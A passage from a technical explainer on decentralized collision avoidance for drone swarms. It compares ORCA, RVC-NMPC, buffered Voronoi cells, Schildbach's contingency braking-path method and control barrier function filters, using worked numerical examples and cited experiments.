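Schildbach objects that ORCA guarantees safety only for a finite time window, provided both drones hold their new velocities. The drones will choose again long before the window ends, but ORCA lacks recursive feasibility, meaning that a safe choice now doesn't guarantee that one will exist at the next step. To guarantee safety without a time limit, a drone must keep enough room to stop. A longer window makes drones react earlier and more gently, but it also brings more neighbours into the calculation.

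The proof also requires the two drones' measurements of the encounter to agree. In the example, **w** lies only 1.15° from the centre line of the cone, a sideways difference of 0.08 m/s. If A's sensors overestimate the northward part of the relative velocity by more than that, A turns north. B turns north too, and they stay on a collision course.

Timing has a milder effect. If B takes its snapshot just after A has turned, it finds that 0.16 m/s of the correction is still needed and makes half of that, leaving 0.08 m/s for later cycles.

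Finally, ORCA assumes that a drone can change its velocity instantly. This is nearly true for the small sidestep in the example, since a drone that accelerates at 3 m/s² needs about 0.05 s to gain 0.16 m/s. But when the half-planes require A to slow from 2 m/s to 0.37 m/s, the change takes more than half a second, so the assumption is far from true.

### Two quadrotors with their own cameras

Conroy and colleagues tested how ORCA copes when these assumptions fail. Their 2014 flights were, to their knowledge, the first use of reciprocal avoidance on real robots that observed each other with onboard sensors. They flew two Parrot AR.Drones, a consumer quadrotor, without GPS or messages between them. Each drone used its forward camera to measure the direction of a printed tag on the other, and worked out the distance from the tag's size in the image. A downward camera measured the drone's own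 speed over the ground, and a filter combined the readings into the other drone's relative position and velocity.

The researchers used the standard ORCA software, except that they modelled each quadrotor as a tall ellipsoid to make the drones less likely to fly through the turbulent air below each other's rotors. Human pilots set the preferred velocities with joysticks and steered the drones straight at each other.

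The drones did not collide in any of the 108 trials. They passed each other smoothly in 74 and began a reciprocal dance in 28. These dances usually involved only one wrong move before the drones agreed on a side, because their measurements became more accurate as they got closer. Conroy and colleagues concluded that none of the earlier ways of allowing for sensor noise could prevent these dances unless the robots coordinated or communicated.

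In the other six trials, one drone failed to track the other and flew straight on, and its neighbour avoided it without help. This worked because ORCA recalculates in every cycle. A drone whose neighbour does nothing makes half the correction in the first cycle, half of the remainder in the next, and so on. In the example, A would reach 0.31 of the required 0.32 m/s after five cycles. Because the correction is never quite complete, each drone's radius in the software needs to be slightly larger than its real radius.

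These results support the rule for two drones that meet head-on with time to correct a mistake. They don't show how a dance would end among ten drones, where another drone may occupy the space to the side. Even for two drones, 108 flights without a collision only rule out a collision rate above 2.7% per encounter, at 95% confidence.

### Allowing for limited acceleration

Real drones take time to reach a new velocity, so they move less far sideways during the change than ORCA's calculation predicts. Modelling each drone with a larger radius makes up for this if the drones are slow. The acceleration-velocity obstacle is a more exact remedy. It is the set of *target* velocities that would lead to a collision once the gradual change is taken into account.

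Suppose that A and B each close 63% of the gap to their target velocity in 0.5 s, and 63% of the remainder in the next 0.5 s. In the 2.5 s before they meet, they move sideways as far as drones that changed velocity instantly would in 2 s. Each therefore has to aim for a sideways speed of 0.20 m/s instead of 0.16 m/s. They still split the correction equally, but each now has to know how quickly the other responds.

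According to Conroy and colleagues, acceleration-velocity obstacles guarantee avoidance for robots that can accelerate in any direction, and later versions cover more complicated dynamics. But a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and tilting takes time.

### Agile flight at 18 m/s

*RVC-NMPC* (Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues, 2026) builds ORCA's limits into the flight controller instead of building the drone's dynamics into the obstacle. The controller uses nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC). In every cycle, it simulates the quadrotor's motion over a short horizon, including its tilt and the thrust of each motor, and searches for the motor commands that best follow a reference path. This path is the fastest route to the goal and ignores the other drones. The reciprocal velocity constraints (RVC) are ORCA half-spaces, one for each neighbour, that keep the drone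 from following the path into a collision.

Earlier controllers of this kind calculated new half-spaces for every step of the horizon, which took so long that designers had to simplify the drone model or accept less frequent updates. Krátký and colleagues calculate them once per cycle, from the current positions and velocities. They justify this by noting that a drone's displacement over any period equals its average velocity multiplied by the time. Because the permitted region is convex, the average is in the region if every velocity the drone flies is. The drone can therefore vary its velocity within the region and be as safe as if it had held one permitted velocity. The argument is weakest at the start of the manoeuvre, because a drone on a collision course always starts outside the region and needs time to enter it.

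The controller also drops each limit from the moment when the two drones would have passed each other, which is 2.5 s ahead in the example with A and B. This change alone shortened flights by 11% in simulation. The limits are also soft, so the controller can break them but incurs a large penalty for doing so. It can therefore always find a command, even in a crowd, but Krátký and colleagues can't prove that the drones will stay apart. The calculation runs 100 times a second on a small onboard computer.

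The main comparison of RVC-NMPC with other planners had ten simulated quadrotors swap places across a circle with a radius of 10 m, with each drone limited to 20 m/s and 40 m/s². RVC-NMPC averaged 3.07 s over 100 trials, with no collisions. The fastest competitor, HDSM, took 4.46 s, or 3.43 s under a looser reading of the limits that allows up to 1.7 times the speed and acceleration in some directions. MADER took 5.28 s, EGO-Swarm-2 took 8.16 s and RBL took 11.59 s. RVC-NMPC's rule uses only positions and velocities, yet it was faster than HDSM, MADER and EGO-Swarm-2, which all need the drones to share their planned trajectories.

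The size of the advantage is less certain. HDSM, MADER and EGO-Swarm-2 ran in their own developers' simulators, which mostly assume perfect control and so tend to favour them. But RVC-NMPC slowed to 3.84 s when the test included air drag, which cuts its lead over HDSM from 31% to 14%.

In a longer simulation, ten drones flew to random goals for three hours in a space of 20 × 20 × 1 m. They covered a combined 628 km, reached speeds of up to 25.9 m/s and never came closer to each other than the minimum distance.

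The real flights were a smaller test, in which three quadrotors swapped places across a 10 m circle nine times. They reached about 18 m/s, and their centres never came closer than 1.79 m. The drones still communicated, as each measured its own position with high-precision GPS and sent it with its velocity over Wi-Fi ten times a second, with an average delay of 14 ms. The rule replaced the exchange of plans, but these flights didn't test whether onboard cameras could also replace the Wi-Fi. In simulation, the controller tolerated random errors of 1 m in position and 2 m/s in velocity, which suggests that cameras might work.

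It is much more sensitive to delay. Four simulated drones coped with delays of up to 50 ms, but collisions became markedly more common above 100 ms. Broadcasts between Phillips and colleagues' quadrotors took several times as long as that. Slower drones would tolerate longer delays, because the danger depends on how far a neighbour can move and how much it can change its velocity before the data arrive.

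Krátký and colleagues tested the controller only in open space, and the distance between drones still dropped sharply a few times during the three-hour simulation. The most critical cases arose when a new limit took effect while a drone was already accelerating as hard as it could to avoid another neighbour.

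## How can a drone that needs room to stop always keep a safe move?

A drone that is already accelerating as hard as it can to avoid one neighbour can do nothing more to avoid a second, so each move must leave it with another safe move. One way to ensure this is to give each drone a region that no other drone may enter.

### Dividing the space halfway between neighbours

A drone's Voronoi cell is the region closer to it than to any other drone, so each side of the cell lies halfway to a neighbour. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells*, move each side inwards by the drone's radius *r*, so that the whole drone stays inside and not only its centre. Let *d* be the distance from drone A to a neighbour and **g** the direction to that neighbour, as a vector of length 1. A's buffered Voronoi cell is then

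{ **x** : **x** · **g** ≤ ½*d* − *r* for every neighbour }

where **x** is a position measured from A. Horaira's drones use these cells with a wider margin for errors.

Drones can safely choose their moves at the same time if each stays in its own cell. A drone can always stay where it is, because as long as no drones overlap, *d* is at least 2*r* and the drone's current position, **x** = 0, is in its cell. Each drone needs to measure only its neighbours' relative positions, whereas ORCA also needs their velocities.

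Zhou and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions between robots that can change velocity instantly. The proof does not cover aircraft with inertia, although they also extended the method to quadrotors and flew five of them in more than 70 trials. Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells*, state that the guarantee fails when acceleration is limited. For example, a drone that flies at 3 m/s, can brake at 3 m/s² and decides every 0.2 s needs 1.5 m to stop. If the side of its cell is 0.7 m ahead, the method allows it to keep flying at full speed because its next position, 0.6 m ahead, is still inside the cell. It is then 0.1 m from the side and can't avoid crossing it.

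Zhu and colleagues respond by moving each side of the drone's cell in by a further *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the drone's speed towards that side and *a* is its maximum acceleration. They describe this margin as a heuristic, and it can be too small when a drone flies into a corner of its cell. For example, a drone with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² might fly into a right-angled corner at 3 m/s, at 45° to each side. It approaches each side at 2.1 m/s, so the formula reserves 0.75 m in front of each. But the drone can't brake at full strength in both directions at once, so it needs 1.5 m along its path to stop, which is 1.06 m towards each side.

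A cell's sides also move when the neighbours do. Suppose drones A and B, each with a radius of 1 m, fly east side by side at 3 m/s with 2.02 m between their centres, and each must keep its whole braking path inside its cell. The boundary between them runs parallel to their paths, so both may fly on. Then A starts to brake but B does not. One cycle later, B is 6 cm ahead, the boundary has tilted slightly, and the end of A's braking path lies about 2 cm outside A's cell. A is in no danger, but the rule now forbids its braking plan. Studt and Schildbach (2026) warn in *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* that even if the new cells don't overlap, they may cut off a braking plan that was valid one cycle earlier.

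Some designers restrict a vehicle's control inputs instead of its position. *Safe Distributed Lane Change Maneuvers for Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives each vehicle a set of permitted inputs, called a "Buffered Input Cell", and proves that vehicles never collide if their inputs stay in these cells at every step.

### Braking paths that every drone can compute

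Contingency Model-based Control (CMC), which Schildbach published in December 2025, keeps the idea of a halfway boundary but draws it between braking paths instead of current positions. Every drone has a fallback manoeuvre, which is a move that it keeps available in case no better safe move exists. In CMC the fallback is always to brake in a straight line at a constant rate. A drone with speed *v*, maximum acceleration *a* and cycle time Δ*t* stops in

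*n* = ⌈*v* / (*a*Δ*t*)⌉ cycles

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. It slows by *v*/*n* in each cycle. With Schildbach's values of 3 m/s² and 0.2 s, a robot at its top speed of 3 m/s stops in five cycles, or one second, and travels 1.5 m.

This braking path involves no further decisions, so any drone that can measure a neighbour's position and velocity can work out the neighbour's whole braking path without knowing its goal or pending move. The path is a reference that both drones calculate in the same way, rather than a prediction, because the neighbour will usually not brake.

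In each cycle, a drone computes the paths that it and each neighbour would follow if both braked now. For each future step, it places a plane halfway between their positions on those paths, at right angles to the line joining them. The drone may then take any move if the braking path starting from where that move ends keeps its centre on its own side of each step's plane and at least its own radius from it.

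The table shows how far a drone at 3 m/s travels if it brakes now and if it flies on for one cycle before braking.

| Time | Brakes now | Flies on for one cycle, then brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.54 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.96 m | 1.14 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.26 m | 1.56 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 1.86 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.50 m | 2.04 m |
| 1.2 s | 1.50 m | 2.10 m |

Suppose A and B fly straight at each other at 3 m/s, each with a radius of 1 m, and their centres are 7 m apart. Their braking paths mirror each other, so every plane is 3.5 m from A, and A's centre may advance by up to 2.5 m. Flying on for another cycle and then braking would take 2.10 m, so A may keep its speed. In the next cycle the centres are 5.8 m apart and A may advance by only 1.9 m, so it has to slow down, but only to 2.67 m/s. With a window of 5 s, the version of ORCA that treats every drone as hovering would limit both drones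 to 0.5 m/s when they are 7 m apart.

Schildbach's robots plan 12 steps ahead towards their goals. The planes constrain only the first move of this plan, which is also the first move of the braking path. The robot can therefore plan a route as though the way ahead were clear, and the planes limit only how far it commits itself in the current cycle.

A drone can't know the length of its next braking path until it has chosen its move. Because its speed changes by at most *a*Δ*t* in one cycle, the path can only be one cycle longer than the current one, the same length, or one cycle shorter. The drone tries these cases in that order and takes the first that gives a consistent answer. If its goal function and the space open to it are both convex, each case is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

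Schildbach adds that a drone can ignore neighbours farther away than roughly twice the braking distance from top speed. In the head-on example, twice the braking distance is 3 m, but the drones must start slowing when the gap between their edges falls below 4.2 m, because each also travels 0.6 m in the cycle before it brakes. A designer choosing a sensor should therefore add this extra 1.2 m to the required range.

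### Why the old braking plan remains valid

The proof of recursive feasibility compares the drones' braking paths from one cycle to the next. Once A and B have each chosen a permitted move, A's next braking path is at least *r* from the plane on one side at every future step, and B's is at least *r* from it on the other, so the paths are at least 2*r* apart. This holds for any permitted moves, because the planes depend only on what both drones could measure before choosing. The rule therefore satisfies the condition *P* × *Q* ⊆ *S* for safe independent choices.

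Both drones then make their moves, measure again and recompute all the braking paths. These match the paths each drone had already checked for itself, because position and velocity determine the path and each drone has ended up where it planned to be. The drones place new planes halfway between these paths. The paths are at least 2*r* apart at every step, so each is at least *r* from the new planes. Braking is therefore a permitted move for both drones, and the same argument applies in every later cycle.

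The argument also requires a drone that has started to brake to still be on its old path when it recalculates. Braking at a constant rate ensures this. A drone at 2 m/s needs 3.3 cycles to stop, rounded up to four, so it slows by 0.5 m/s per cycle. One cycle later it flies at 1.5 m/s and needs 2.5 cycles, rounded up to three, so it again slows by 0.5 m/s per cycle, and its new plan is the old one with the first step removed.

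In the example with two drones side by side, the planes still tilt when B flies on. But each plane now lies halfway between where A and B would be at the same moment on their braking paths. A's braking path stays at least 1 m from every plane, however it tilts.

The proof assumes that every drone has a permitted move at the start. A new drone can join the swarm in flight if its arrival leaves all the others with a permitted move.

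### Between one step and the next

CMC tests the distance between drones only at the end of each cycle, and the proof covers only those instants. Suppose A flies east and B flies west, each at 3 m/s, and B starts 0.54 m ahead of A and 1.93 m to its north. Their centres are 2.004 m apart. If both brake, B is 0.54 m behind A one cycle later, so their centres are again 2.004 m apart, and the distance then grows. Every test succeeds, so this start counts as safe under the proof. But the drones pass each other mid-cycle with their centres only 1.93 m apart, so they overlap by 7 cm. Steering apart could not prevent this, because they draw level after 0.09 s and could add only about 2 cm of separation in that time.

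For drones that fly at up to 3 m/s, a designer can close this gap in the guarantee by adding 6 cm to each drone's radius in the software. Two such drones move at most 1.2 m relative to each other in one cycle. If they are at least 2 m apart at the start and end of the cycle, they can't overlap by more than about 12 cm in between, even allowing for the curve in their paths. Longer cycles or faster drones require a larger margin.

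### Five simulated robots

Schildbach illustrated CMC with two simulations, each of five robots with a radius of 1 m moving in two dimensions. In one, the robots moved around a 20 × 20 m square for 80 s and received new random targets every 20 s. In the other, they had 30 s to pass through a bottleneck and reach targets arranged in reverse order on the far side. The simulator did not stop robots from overlapping, so only the control rule kept them apart, and no two centres came closer than 2 m.

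At one point in the first simulation, two targets were less than 2 m apart. The first robot to arrive reached its target, and the other had to stop short of its own because the two could not negotiate.

Deadlocks occasionally occurred in both simulations. When two drones meet exactly head-on, they brake until they almost touch. The planes would let them move sideways, but doing so brings neither closer to its goal, so a drone that only minimises its distance to the goal stays put. Schildbach suggests further rules to reduce deadlocks.

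The simulations satisfied all the assumptions of the proof, so they could reveal mistakes in it but not show how CMC performs in real conditions. The square was also fairly uncrowded, with the five robots covering 4% of it, and Schildbach did not compare CMC with another method on the same tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

CMC assumes all drones are identical. Suppose B can brake at only 2 m/s², but A treats B as identical to itself. From 3 m/s, B needs eight cycles and 2.4 m to stop, 0.9 m more than A calculates. If they meet head-on, A places the last plane 0.45 m too close to B.

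Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, simulated teams of up to 30 robots of five kinds, including car-like robots that can't turn on the spot. Each robot had a braking manoeuvre suited to its own steering. Before a group of nearby robots moved, a filter checked that every pair could still brake safely afterwards. With 30 robots, the robots kept the required distances in all 50 trials. When the filter used one common braking model for all the robots, some of them came too close in 28% of trials. A swarm can therefore mix different drones, but each has to know how its neighbours brake, for example by recognising their type.

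The same experiments show why CMC needs fixed planes. The filter blends each robot's preferred control with its braking control, and all the robots in a group must use the same blend. Kim and colleagues also tested letting each robot choose its own blend, assuming its neighbours would choose the same one. In 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots, this produced combinations that failed the braking test, although each robot's own check had succeeded. Using one blend for the whole group prevented this, but the robots then have to combine their check results, which in practice requires messages. CMC avoids the problem without messages because each drone tests its own path against a plane that doesn't depend on its neighbour's choice.

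CMC is sensitive to small errors in measured speed because its formula rounds the number of braking cycles up to a whole number. A drone at 2.40 m/s stops in four cycles and travels 0.96 m. At 2.41 m/s it needs 4.02 cycles, which the formula rounds up to five, so it brakes more gently and travels 1.21 m. An error of 1 cm/s thus moves the calculated stopping point by 24 cm. This is not rare, since a drone braking from 3 m/s passes through exactly 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 m/s, where the rounding changes. A light gust can have the same effect by leaving the drone slightly faster than planned. The rule may then forbid its braking path, even though the drone could still stop almost where it intended by braking at full strength.

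The drones also need synchronised clocks. If B takes its snapshot 0.1 s after A, drones flying at 3 m/s may have moved 0.3 m in between, so the two compute different planes. Finally, Schildbach's robots can switch instantly from full acceleration to full braking, but a quadrotor has to tilt first. If tilting takes 0.1 s, a drone at 3 m/s flies about 0.3 m farther than its braking path allows. Schildbach leaves noise, disturbances, clock errors and more realistic dynamics to later work.

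### Follow-up work in 2026

Studt and Schildbach addressed dynamics in May 2026 by giving each drone a ball-shaped safe set that is large enough for it to come to rest inside. No two drones' safe sets overlap, and the drones don't all have to brake in a straight line. After every move, each drone calculates new safe sets for itself and all the others. If none of the new sets overlap, all the drones switch to them. If some do, any drone whose new set overlaps another drone's new or old set keeps its old one. It can still stop there because it always keeps a braking plan that fits inside its old set. Aircraft that can't hover would need a region where they can stay indefinitely, such as a holding circle, instead of a stopping point.

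This version also assumes exact measurements and a common clock, and every drone has to detect all the others and store their previous safe sets. Studt and Schildbach say that it doesn't guarantee that the drones will avoid deadlock.

*Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (Studt and Schildbach, August 2026) describes a version in which vehicles don't need to see the whole swarm. Each vehicle uses only a neighbour's current state to compute a region that is certain to contain the neighbour's safe set. It places a dividing plane between that region and its own whenever the two regions are apart, and keeps the old plane while they overlap. It needs to detect other vehicles only within twice the radius of the largest region.

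In a simulated test of this method, 50 vehicles crossed a four-way junction, and none had information about whether the others would turn or go straight on. The vehicles drove at up to 3 m/s, braked at up to 2 m/s² and had a sensing range of 6.5 m. All 50 reached their exits. The smallest distance between any two vehicles' centres was 1.026 m, and the collision distance was 0.8 m.

Safe sets also make collisions between steps less likely. During each cycle, a vehicle starts and ends in a convex region that no other vehicle may enter, so the straight line between those two positions is also inside the region. The vehicle can leave the region only if the slight curve of its actual path takes it outside. A drawback is that the simulated regions reserve stopping room in every direction, although a moving vehicle needs it mainly in front.

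The August proof still relies on exact models and on vehicles detecting every neighbour that matters. Studt and Schildbach leave disturbances and experiments on real vehicles to future work. Kim and colleagues tested their filter on five real robots, which kept the required distances as they crossed a shared space. Without the filter, the robots came too close. But these were ground robots that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s. At that speed, a robot that can brake at 3 m/s² needs only 1.5 cm to stop.

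## How can two drones share one limit on their accelerations?

Two drones can limit how fast they approach each other instead of reserving room to stop. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) calculates this limit from their combined maximum braking, then converts it into a limit on their accelerations. Unlike ORCA, the method therefore doesn't assume that a drone can change its velocity instantly.

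### The fastest safe approach

Suppose the centres of drones A and B are a distance *D* apart and must stay at least *D*ₛ apart. The drones approach each other at a closing speed *c*, and their maximum accelerations are α_A and α_B. If both brake as hard as they can, the closing speed falls at a rate of α_A + α_B. They keep the safety distance if

*c* ≤ √(2(α_A + α_B)(*D* − *D*ₛ))

For example, two drones that are 14 m apart, with a safety distance of 2 m, and can each brake at 3 m/s² may close at up to √(2 × 6 × 12) = 12 m/s. From that speed, braking together takes 2 s and uses all 12 m they have to spare.

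Braking here means reducing the closing speed, not necessarily stopping. If A hovers while B approaches at 12 m/s, B would need 24 m to stop on its own. The drones are safe only if A backs away while B brakes, so that after 2 s both fly in the same direction at 6 m/s. Under CMC, B could not fly this fast, because it must be able to stop on its own side of the boundary.

The difference between the permitted and the actual closing speed is

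*h* = √(2(α_A + α_B)(*D* − *D*ₛ)) − *c*

Wang and colleagues use *h* as a control barrier function. Such a function depends on the system's state and is non-negative when the system is safe, and the controller limits how fast it decreases. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the drones in the example have a margin of *h* = 2 m/s.

### Why the neighbour's pending move is in the formula

The controller has to stop *h* from falling below zero. Wang and colleagues require

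d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*³

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The drones may use up a large margin quickly, but they must slow down as it shrinks, and once it reaches zero they may not reduce it any further.

The margin shrinks because the gap is closing, and it shrinks faster if the drones accelerate towards each other. Let *u*_A be A's acceleration towards B and *u*_B be B's acceleration towards A, so that negative values mean braking. For drones that meet head-on, the condition becomes

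*u*_A + *u*_B ≤ γ*h*³ − (α_A + α_B)*c* / √(2(α_A + α_B)(*D* − *D*ₛ))

The table gives this limit for the two drones 14 m apart, with γ = 0.5 s/m².

| Closing speed | *h* | Upper limit on *u*_A + *u*_B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s | 3 m/s | 9 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s | −1 m/s² |
| 11 m/s | 1 m/s | −5 m/s² |
| 12 m/s | 0 m/s | −6 m/s² |

At 9 m/s the limit has no effect, since the two drones' accelerations can't total more than 6 m/s² anyway. At 10 m/s their braking has to total at least 1 m/s². At 12 m/s both have to brake as hard as they can.

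Both drones' accelerations are in the formula, and each drone chooses its own without seeing the other's. At 10 m/s, either drone could do all the braking, or A could brake at 3 m/s² while B speeds up at 2 m/s². But if each leaves the braking to the other, neither brakes. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the same point about shared safety constraints in general, stating that a single agent can't solve for a safe control from its own information alone.

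### Three ways to split the limit

Wang and colleagues compare three strategies, which they call A, B and C, for giving each drone a separate limit on its acceleration.

Strategy A splits the rate at which *h* falls. Each drone is responsible for the part that its own velocity and acceleration cause, so the faster drone has to brake harder. Strategy B splits the whole right-hand side of the formula in proportion to the drones' maximum accelerations, so the more agile drone does more of the braking. Strategy C does the same when drones meet head-on, but treats sideways motion differently.

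The table shows all three strategies in the same encounter at 14 m, with drone A flying at 6 m/s and drone B at 4 m/s. To use any of them, a drone must know its own maximum acceleration and its neighbour's relative position and velocity.

| Strategy | What else the drone must know | Limit for drone A | Limit for drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its own velocity and the neighbour's maximum acceleration | −1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
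| B | The neighbour's maximum acceleration | −0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
| C | Its own velocity and a cautious estimate of the neighbour's maximum acceleration | −0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |

In each row the two limits add up to −1 m/s², the original limit, so every split satisfies the condition *P* × *Q* ⊆ *S* for safe independent choices. Close to the boundary, Strategy A can require a drone to brake harder than it is able to. For example, if drone A flies at 8 m/s and drone B at 4 m/s, drone A would have to brake at 4 m/s², but its maximum is 3 m/s². Strategy B never requires more than a drone's maximum braking in a head-on encounter with one neighbour, as long as *h* is not negative.

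Wang and colleagues prefer strategy C because a simple robot may not be able to identify its neighbour's type. They list it as needing no information about the neighbour's limits, but the formula still contains the neighbour's maximum acceleration. They prove that the drones stay safe if each uses an estimate no higher than the true value. A drone can start with the lowest maximum acceleration in the swarm and raise its estimate when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder.

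The treatment of sideways motion makes these estimates safe. When two drones move sideways relative to each other, their closing speed falls even if neither brakes, so the formula allows them a little more acceleration. Suppose both can accelerate at 3 m/s² but each assumes that the other can manage only 2 m/s². Each then takes a share of 3/5, so under Strategy B they would take 120% of the sideways allowance between them. Strategy C divides the allowance according to the drones' own velocities, so the shares always total 100%.

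However, a cautious estimate makes the drone brake harder. In the example at 10 m/s, if drone A assumes that drone B can brake at only 2 m/s², A must brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s².

The drones can use different values of γ, because adding their limits gives the original formula with a weighted average of the two values in place of γ. A drone with a larger γ brakes later and leaves its neighbour to do more of the avoiding. In a simulation, the robot with the larger γ kept a straight course while the other went around it. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers could use this to give some robots priority, like ambulances in road traffic.

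Newer systems still use the simplest split. In *Distributed Event-Triggered Distance-Based Formation Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the two agents in each pair share the constraint equally.

All these proofs assume the accelerations change continuously. A real drone holds each acceleration for a whole cycle, so it needs extra margin or a discrete-time version of the condition.

### Changing the intended command as little as possible

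Once each drone has its own limits, it still has to pick an acceleration. Wang and colleagues use a safety filter, which is a check that changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep it within safe limits. The drone's navigation software proposes an acceleration **û** without considering collisions, and the filter finds the **u** that minimises

|**u** − **û**|²

subject to one limit for each neighbour and the drone's own maximum acceleration. This is a quadratic program: the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the limits are linear. Computers solve such problems quickly enough to repeat the calculation in every cycle.

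Suppose the software on drone A proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² towards drone B and 0.5 m/s² to the left, but A's limit requires it to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. The filter changes the forward part from 1 to −0.5 m/s² and keeps the leftward part the same. If the software had proposed braking at 1 m/s², the filter would have changed nothing. Designers can therefore add the filter to an existing controller for formation flying or search without redesigning the controller.

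A drone can leave distant neighbours out of the calculation. If the drones in the example have a top speed of 6 m/s, the formula in the 2016 paper gives a radius of about 20 m, beyond which no neighbour can affect the result.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on three small wheeled robots that could accelerate at 2 m/s² and one large robot limited to 0.5 m/s². In a pair of one small and one large robot, the small one therefore takes 80% of the limit. The robots' controllers ignored collisions and directed the four to swap places across a rectangle. As they met in the middle, the small robots turned aside and the large one kept going, and all four reached their goals.

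### Quadrotors with a detection range of 3.9 m

Goarin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Collision Avoidance in Quadrotor Teams*, build a barrier function into a quadrotor's flight controller. The controller plans the thrust of all four motors over the next second. Its barrier function is the squared distance between two drones' centres minus the square of the distance they must keep. Since this contains no velocities, acceleration appears only in its second derivative, and the condition becomes

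*h*″ + 22*h*′ + 36*h* ≥ 0

where the primes stand for rates of change and Goarin and colleagues chose 22 and 36 by tuning.

Each drone applies the whole limit to its own acceleration, assuming that its neighbour will keep its current velocity. In case the neighbour turns suddenly, it also acts as if the neighbour were flying straight at it at their full relative speed, even if the neighbour is on course to pass well to one side. When two drones have to brake, each makes the whole correction, so together they brake more than they need to. When they have room to spare, both may use the same room, but the limit requires them to brake before it runs out.

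A drone that can detect neighbours only at short range may start braking too late. Goarin and colleagues used drones that flew at up to 1.5 m/s and could accelerate at 2 m/s². For two such drones meeting head-on, the team calculated a minimum detection range of 3.9 m, including 0.3 m for the controller's time step. The drones could physically stop in time from about 1.9 m, so the barrier condition needs about twice the range needed for braking alone.

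In simulations with up to ten quadrotors and 20 obstacles, a range of 3.9 m was no less safe than an unlimited one. Teams of up to five drones with up to five obstacles always kept the required distances. Teams of ten drones with ten or more obstacles violated these distances up to four times in ten runs. Violations rose sharply when the ranges were just above the safety distances, 1 m for other drones and 1.5 m for obstacles.

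Three real quadrotors then crossed between three obstacles in a 10 × 6 m indoor space, flying back and forth five times. Each ran the controller on board about 160 times a second, and their centres stayed at least the required 0.8 m apart. But a motion capture system located the drones, and they received one another's data by radio, so the 3.9 m range was a setting in the software. The flights didn't test whether a drone's own sensors could provide the same data.

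*Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* (2026) also adds a barrier-function filter to a quadrotor team's navigation, and allows for errors in a learned model of the drones.

### When a drone has no permitted acceleration

Some violations in those simulations occurred even with unlimited range, because the controller could not find a solution. The limits from several neighbours can conflict, as ORCA's half-planes can.

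Suppose drone A hovers with B 2.75 m to its east and C 2.75 m to its west, both flying towards it at 2 m/s. As before, the safety distance is 2 m, each drone can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and γ is 0.5 s/m². The accelerations of A and B away from each other have to add up to at least 3.5 m/s², and so do those of A and C. Under an equal split, A has to accelerate at 1.75 m/s² or more both west, away from B, and east, away from C. It can't do both at once, so its quadratic program has no solution.

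Yet the three drones have a safe joint action. A can stay where it is while B and C brake, because each of them can stop within 0.67 m and has 0.75 m available. The conflict arises because the pairwise formula requires A to accelerate in one direction to avoid B and in the opposite direction to avoid C.

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) has robots brake as hard as they can when the quadratic program has no solution. This works in the example if B and C brake fully too. If they brake only by their own shares, they end up slightly less than 2 m from A.

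The choice of barrier function also affects how soon a drone has no safe velocity left. Sánchez Roncero, Cabral Muchacho and Ögren (2024), in *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a filter that required every relative velocity to stay outside the velocity obstacle. The filter found no safe velocity in their scenarios with eight and twelve agents. They then penalised entering the velocity obstacle instead of forbidding it, and kept only a braking-distance condition as a strict limit. The agents followed smooth paths in every scenario, although in the simulation they knew one another's exact positions and velocities.

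A drone might also notice that its options are shrinking before they run out. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how much room a drone has left when all its limits apply at once. In their simplest case, a drone flies away from two ground stations at about 20 m/s and has to stay within radio range of both. It could satisfy the limit for one station by braking and steering towards that station, but it can't steer towards both, and braking alone is not enough. Half a second before the conflict, an ordinary filter still finds a permitted acceleration and gives no warning.

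The new controller tests nine accelerations between the ordinary filter's choice and the one that leaves the most room. For each, it predicts how much room will be left after the next cycle, then picks the one closest to the ordinary filter's choice that leaves enough. In a simulated mission at sea, four drones had to reach a vessel while maintaining radio links. The ordinary filter ran out of permitted accelerations in all 20 runs of the harder version. The new controller started intervening one to two seconds before that point and completed all 20 runs.

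These drones stayed about 400 m apart, so the conflicts came mainly from the limits on radio range, and the test provides little evidence about crowded swarms. Yang and He also replace each neighbour's pending acceleration with its previous one, and their prediction uses the commands that the ordinary filter would give the other drones. Drones in a real swarm would probably need to send each other those commands.

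### How safe drones block one another

A filter that always makes the smallest change can also lead to deadlock. In the earlier example, the filter removed drone A's forward acceleration and kept its leftward acceleration. If the navigation software proposes flying straight ahead, there is no sideways acceleration to keep, and the filter doesn't add any.

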